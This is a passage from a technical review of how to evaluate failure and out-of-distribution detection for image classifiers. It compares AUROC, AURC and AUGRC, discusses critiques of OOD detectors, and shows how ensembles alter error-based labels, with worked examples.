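In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) also want researchers to judge confidence scores by the classifier's failures, but they see a problem with using AUROC for this. Here AUROC measures how well the scores separate correct predictions from wrong ones, so a method that changes the classifier also changes the errors it is tested on. Such a method can raise its AUROC by making the classifier worse, if the added errors are easy to detect.

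Their remedy comes from selective classification, which studies classifiers that may decline to answer. Coverage is the share of all inputs that the system accepts at a given threshold. Risk, as in Kim and colleagues' benchmark, is the share of accepted inputs that it gets wrong. The risk-coverage curve plots the risk at each level of coverage. A clinic that can send 20% of its images to a specialist would look up the risk at 80% coverage. A user who can tolerate a 5% risk would look for the highest coverage that stays within that limit. *SIEVES* (2026) reports this second kind of figure for models that answer questions about images. The area under the whole curve is called AURC.

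Jaeger and colleagues calculated AURC for methods from several fields. These are their results for MSP and the Mahalanobis detector with vision transformers trained on CIFAR-100:

| Test inputs | MSP, AURC | Mahalanobis, AURC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 0.014 | 0.021 |
| Corrupted images | 0.069 | 0.083 |
| Unseen kinds of known classes | 0.070 | 0.158 |
| New classes, CIFAR-10 | 0.238 | 0.219 |
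| New classes, TinyImageNet | 0.255 | 0.222 |
| New classes, house numbers | 0.456 | 0.470 |

To test unseen kinds, the classifier was trained to recognise CIFAR-100's groups of related classes, with one class left out of each group. MSP was better whenever the correct label was one of the network's classes, while the Mahalanobis detector was better on two of the three sets of new classes. Its lead on TinyImageNet is doubtful because the images came from the resized collection released with ODIN, which has the artefacts described earlier.

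In the rest of the study, no method from the literature beat the softmax baselines across all kinds of failure, and methods designed for OOD detection did best mainly on far-OOD classes. Averly and Chao reached a similar conclusion about MSP using different classifiers and a different measure.

Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding can make MSP look worse than it is. Computers usually store softmax probabilities as 32-bit numbers, and a very confident network produces many that round to exactly 1, so MSP can't rank them against each other. For a transformer trained on CIFAR-10, MSP's AUROC for separating correct from wrong predictions was 94.9% with 64-bit numbers but 85.9% with 32-bit ones. This 9-point difference is larger than many published gains over MSP.

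### What do detectors actually measure?

A detector can only catch errors or unfamiliar inputs if its score responds to them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that MSP and other output-based scores measure how unsure the classifier is about which known class to choose, and that feature-based scores measure how unusual the features are. Neither is the same as the probability that an input comes from a different distribution.

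A classifier can have low confidence on images from the classes it was trained on. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, and output-based scores separated these from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 60%. A classifier can also label OOD images with high confidence. Across 14 networks and three OOD datasets, an MSP threshold that accepts 95% of ID images also accepted an average of 66.5% of OOD images.

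The features may also lack the necessary information. A network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks never has to learn how cats differ from dogs. In the paper's test of such a network on dogs, the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 53.7%. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) makes this argument mathematically for linear models, much as Long and colleagues did.

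The 2025 paper estimated how much information remains by training a linear classifier on the features, using labelled ID and OOD images. The classifier's AUROC serves as a ceiling for detectors that see only ID data. Even with the largest DINOv2 model, the ceiling was more than 5 points below 100% for ImageNet and a set of new classes with no overlap in meaning. A non-linear classifier or one that uses earlier layers might separate more of the images, so the paper's description of this error as irreducible is too strong.

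Real detectors also fell well short of this ceiling. Restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the most useful directions in feature space raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the directions useful for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others, so choosing them requires knowing what the OOD data will look like.

Modelling the ID data perfectly would not solve this either. By Bayes' rule, the probability that x is OOD depends on the ratio p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID). Suppose ID values are normally distributed around 0 and OOD values around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The ratio is then exp(2x − 2). A value of −3 is almost certainly ID, because it is about 3,000 times rarer among OOD data than among ID data. A detector based on rarity would still flag it, because it is very rare among ID data too.

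Adding an "anything else" class to the classifier helps only if the class's training examples resemble the later OOD inputs. In the paper's experiment, a network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It assigned bottles and cans to the extra class but failed on hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines.

Only part of this critique applies to error-based labels. Under those labels, a detector is right to reject a familiar photograph that the classifier is unsure about and gets wrong, so uncertainty about the photograph's class is a useful signal. A dog that the classifier confidently calls a cat is a failure under either kind of label. The 2025 paper recommends methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution, not a switch to error-based labels. It also recommends that researchers decide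 whether they want models to cope with changed inputs or to flag them.

In the paper's CIFAR-10 experiment, outlier exposure improved the detection of most new classes but lowered accuracy on images of known classes whose appearance had changed by more than 10%. A standard OOD test would measure only the improvement, while a risk-coverage curve that included the changed images would also count the additional errors.

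Later work supports parts of the critique. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, investigated a detector for document images that had an AUROC of only 32.6%. The score was low because the test treated memos as OOD although the model had been trained on them. Retraining without memos raised the AUROC to 91.1%, so a low score can come from a faulty benchmark. But in the 19 corrected tests, a classifier that had seen labelled OOD examples reached between 87% and 100%, and no detector without such examples matched it. Balachandran regards the two findings as complementary.

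*MOOD* (2026) shows that a detector can fail at OOD detection and still be useful. It tested detectors on models that predict the properties of materials. On average, the detectors were close to chance at separating ID from OOD materials. Yet for every detector, in most settings, withholding the predictions it ranked least reliable reduced the error more than withholding predictions at random.

### The case for keeping fixed labels

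New classes can matter for reasons other than the errors they cause. A diagnostic system may be wrong because a scan is blurred or because the patient has a disease it has never seen. Both cases get z = −1, but a blurred scan needs to be repeated, while a new disease calls for a specialist and perhaps a warning to other hospitals. A detector can improve its error-based score by catching more blurred scans while still missing the new disease. Averly and Chao report each group separately, which would reveal this problem, but a single AURC over mixed data would hide it.

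A correct answer can also be a matter of luck. If a classifier of cats and dogs guesses on photographs too blurred to recognise, it will be right about half the time. The images it gets right are labelled z = +1 and the rest z = −1, but nothing in the images distinguishes the two groups, so even the best possible detector would separate them no better than chance. An engineer would probably want to reject all of these images and clean the camera. Guidance from the European Union's aviation regulator likewise treats monitoring a model's inputs and monitoring its outputs as separate tasks, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026).

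Labels based on the model's errors also change every time someone retrains the model. A detector that scored well on the old classifier has to be tested again on the new one, and a difference between the two scores may come from the labels, the detector or both. With fixed OOD labels, one can also test on images of known classes without knowing which class each one shows.

The strongest objection to AURC as a measure of detection is that it mixes detection with accuracy. The mixture is easiest to see in AUGRC, the related measure that Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) introduced it because AURC gives too much weight to a few very confident errors. AUGRC counts accepted errors as a share of all inputs instead of only the accepted ones, and it equals

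AUGRC = (1 − AUROC_f) · a · (1 − a) + ½ (1 − a)²

where a is the accuracy and AUROC_f measures how well the confidence separates correct from wrong predictions. The right-hand term depends only on accuracy. Suppose that on the blurred photographs AUROC_f is 80% for classifier A, which gets 90 right, and 90% for classifier B, which gets 60 right. AUGRC is then 0.023 for A and 0.104 for B. B's confidence is better at revealing B's mistakes, but B makes so many that its AUGRC is more than four times as high.

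Jaeger and colleagues consider this mixture an advantage, because the wrong answers that reach users harm them whether better classification or better detection would have prevented those answers. Subtracting the best AURC possible for that classifier removes the effect of accuracy, as in the earlier calculation with Kim and colleagues' results. Jaeger and colleagues object that this brings back the original problem, where a method can improve its score by making extra errors that are easy to detect.

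AURC and AUGRC suit someone choosing a system to deploy, but a claim that a method recognises unfamiliar inputs needs a separate test of how well it detects them.

### Ensembles change the labels

Error-based labels (z) cause no problem for post-hoc detectors that don't change the predictions, as long as all the detectors run on the same classifier. A deep ensemble does change the predictions, because averaging corrects some of the members' mistakes and occasionally adds new ones. An ensemble and a single network therefore have different z labels for the same images.

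This can make a better system look like a worse detector. Suppose a single network labels ten images, and its errors are at positions 6, 9 and 10 when the images are sorted from most to least confident. An ensemble sorts them in the same order but corrects the errors at positions 9 and 10. These were the easy ones to detect, since the network had little confidence in them. Only the error at position 6 remains:

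| | One network | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 90% |
| AUROC, correct against wrong | 90% | 56% |
| Risk at 50% coverage | 0% | 0% |
| Risk at 80% coverage | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Risk at 90% coverage | 22.2% | 11.1% |
| Risk at 100% coverage | 30% | 10% |
| AURC | 0.096 | 0.065 |

The ensemble's AUROC drops by 34 points, although it lets through no more errors than the single network at any coverage. The risk-coverage curve compares the two systems sensibly because both are tested on the same ten images and must answer the same number of them at each coverage.

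Averly and Chao's threshold also sets different requirements for the two systems. If a single network classifies 80 of 100 ID images correctly, its detector has to accept 76 of those 80. If an ensemble classifies 84 correctly, its detector has to accept 80 of those 84, including some difficult images that the single network got wrong. That may require a lower threshold, which would also accept more images from new classes.

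Neither Averly and Chao nor Jaeger and colleagues tested deep ensembles. Their closest evidence comes from dropout, which also averages several predictions. Jaeger and colleagues compared it with ConfidNet, which trains an extra part of the network to predict how likely the answer is to be correct. ConfidNet had the better AUROC between correct and wrong predictions on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, as its developers had reported. But dropout had made the classifier more accurate, and dropout's AURC was lower, which is better, on both datasets. The difference was only 0.0001 on CIFAR-10, while on CIFAR-100 the scores were 0.067 for dropout and 0.073 for ConfidNet.

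Risk-coverage curves can also compare different scores for the same ensemble, whose predictions and therefore labels stay fixed. In *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026), the average AURC was 0.031 for MSP and 0.045 for mutual information. Disagreement therefore predicted the ensemble's errors less well than its top probability did, much as Xia and Bouganis found for new classes.

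To compare an ensemble with a single network, one can plot both curves on the same mixture of ID images, changed images and new classes, and repeat this with different shares of each, since the risk depends on the mixture. The curves show which system gives fewer wrong answers at the coverage a user needs. A separate AUROC can then test whether the ensemble is also better at recognising new classes. It uses only the ID images that both systems classify correctly and the new-class images, which both always get wrong. Every image then has the same label for both systems, and the extra ID images that the ensemble classifies correctly don't raise its score.
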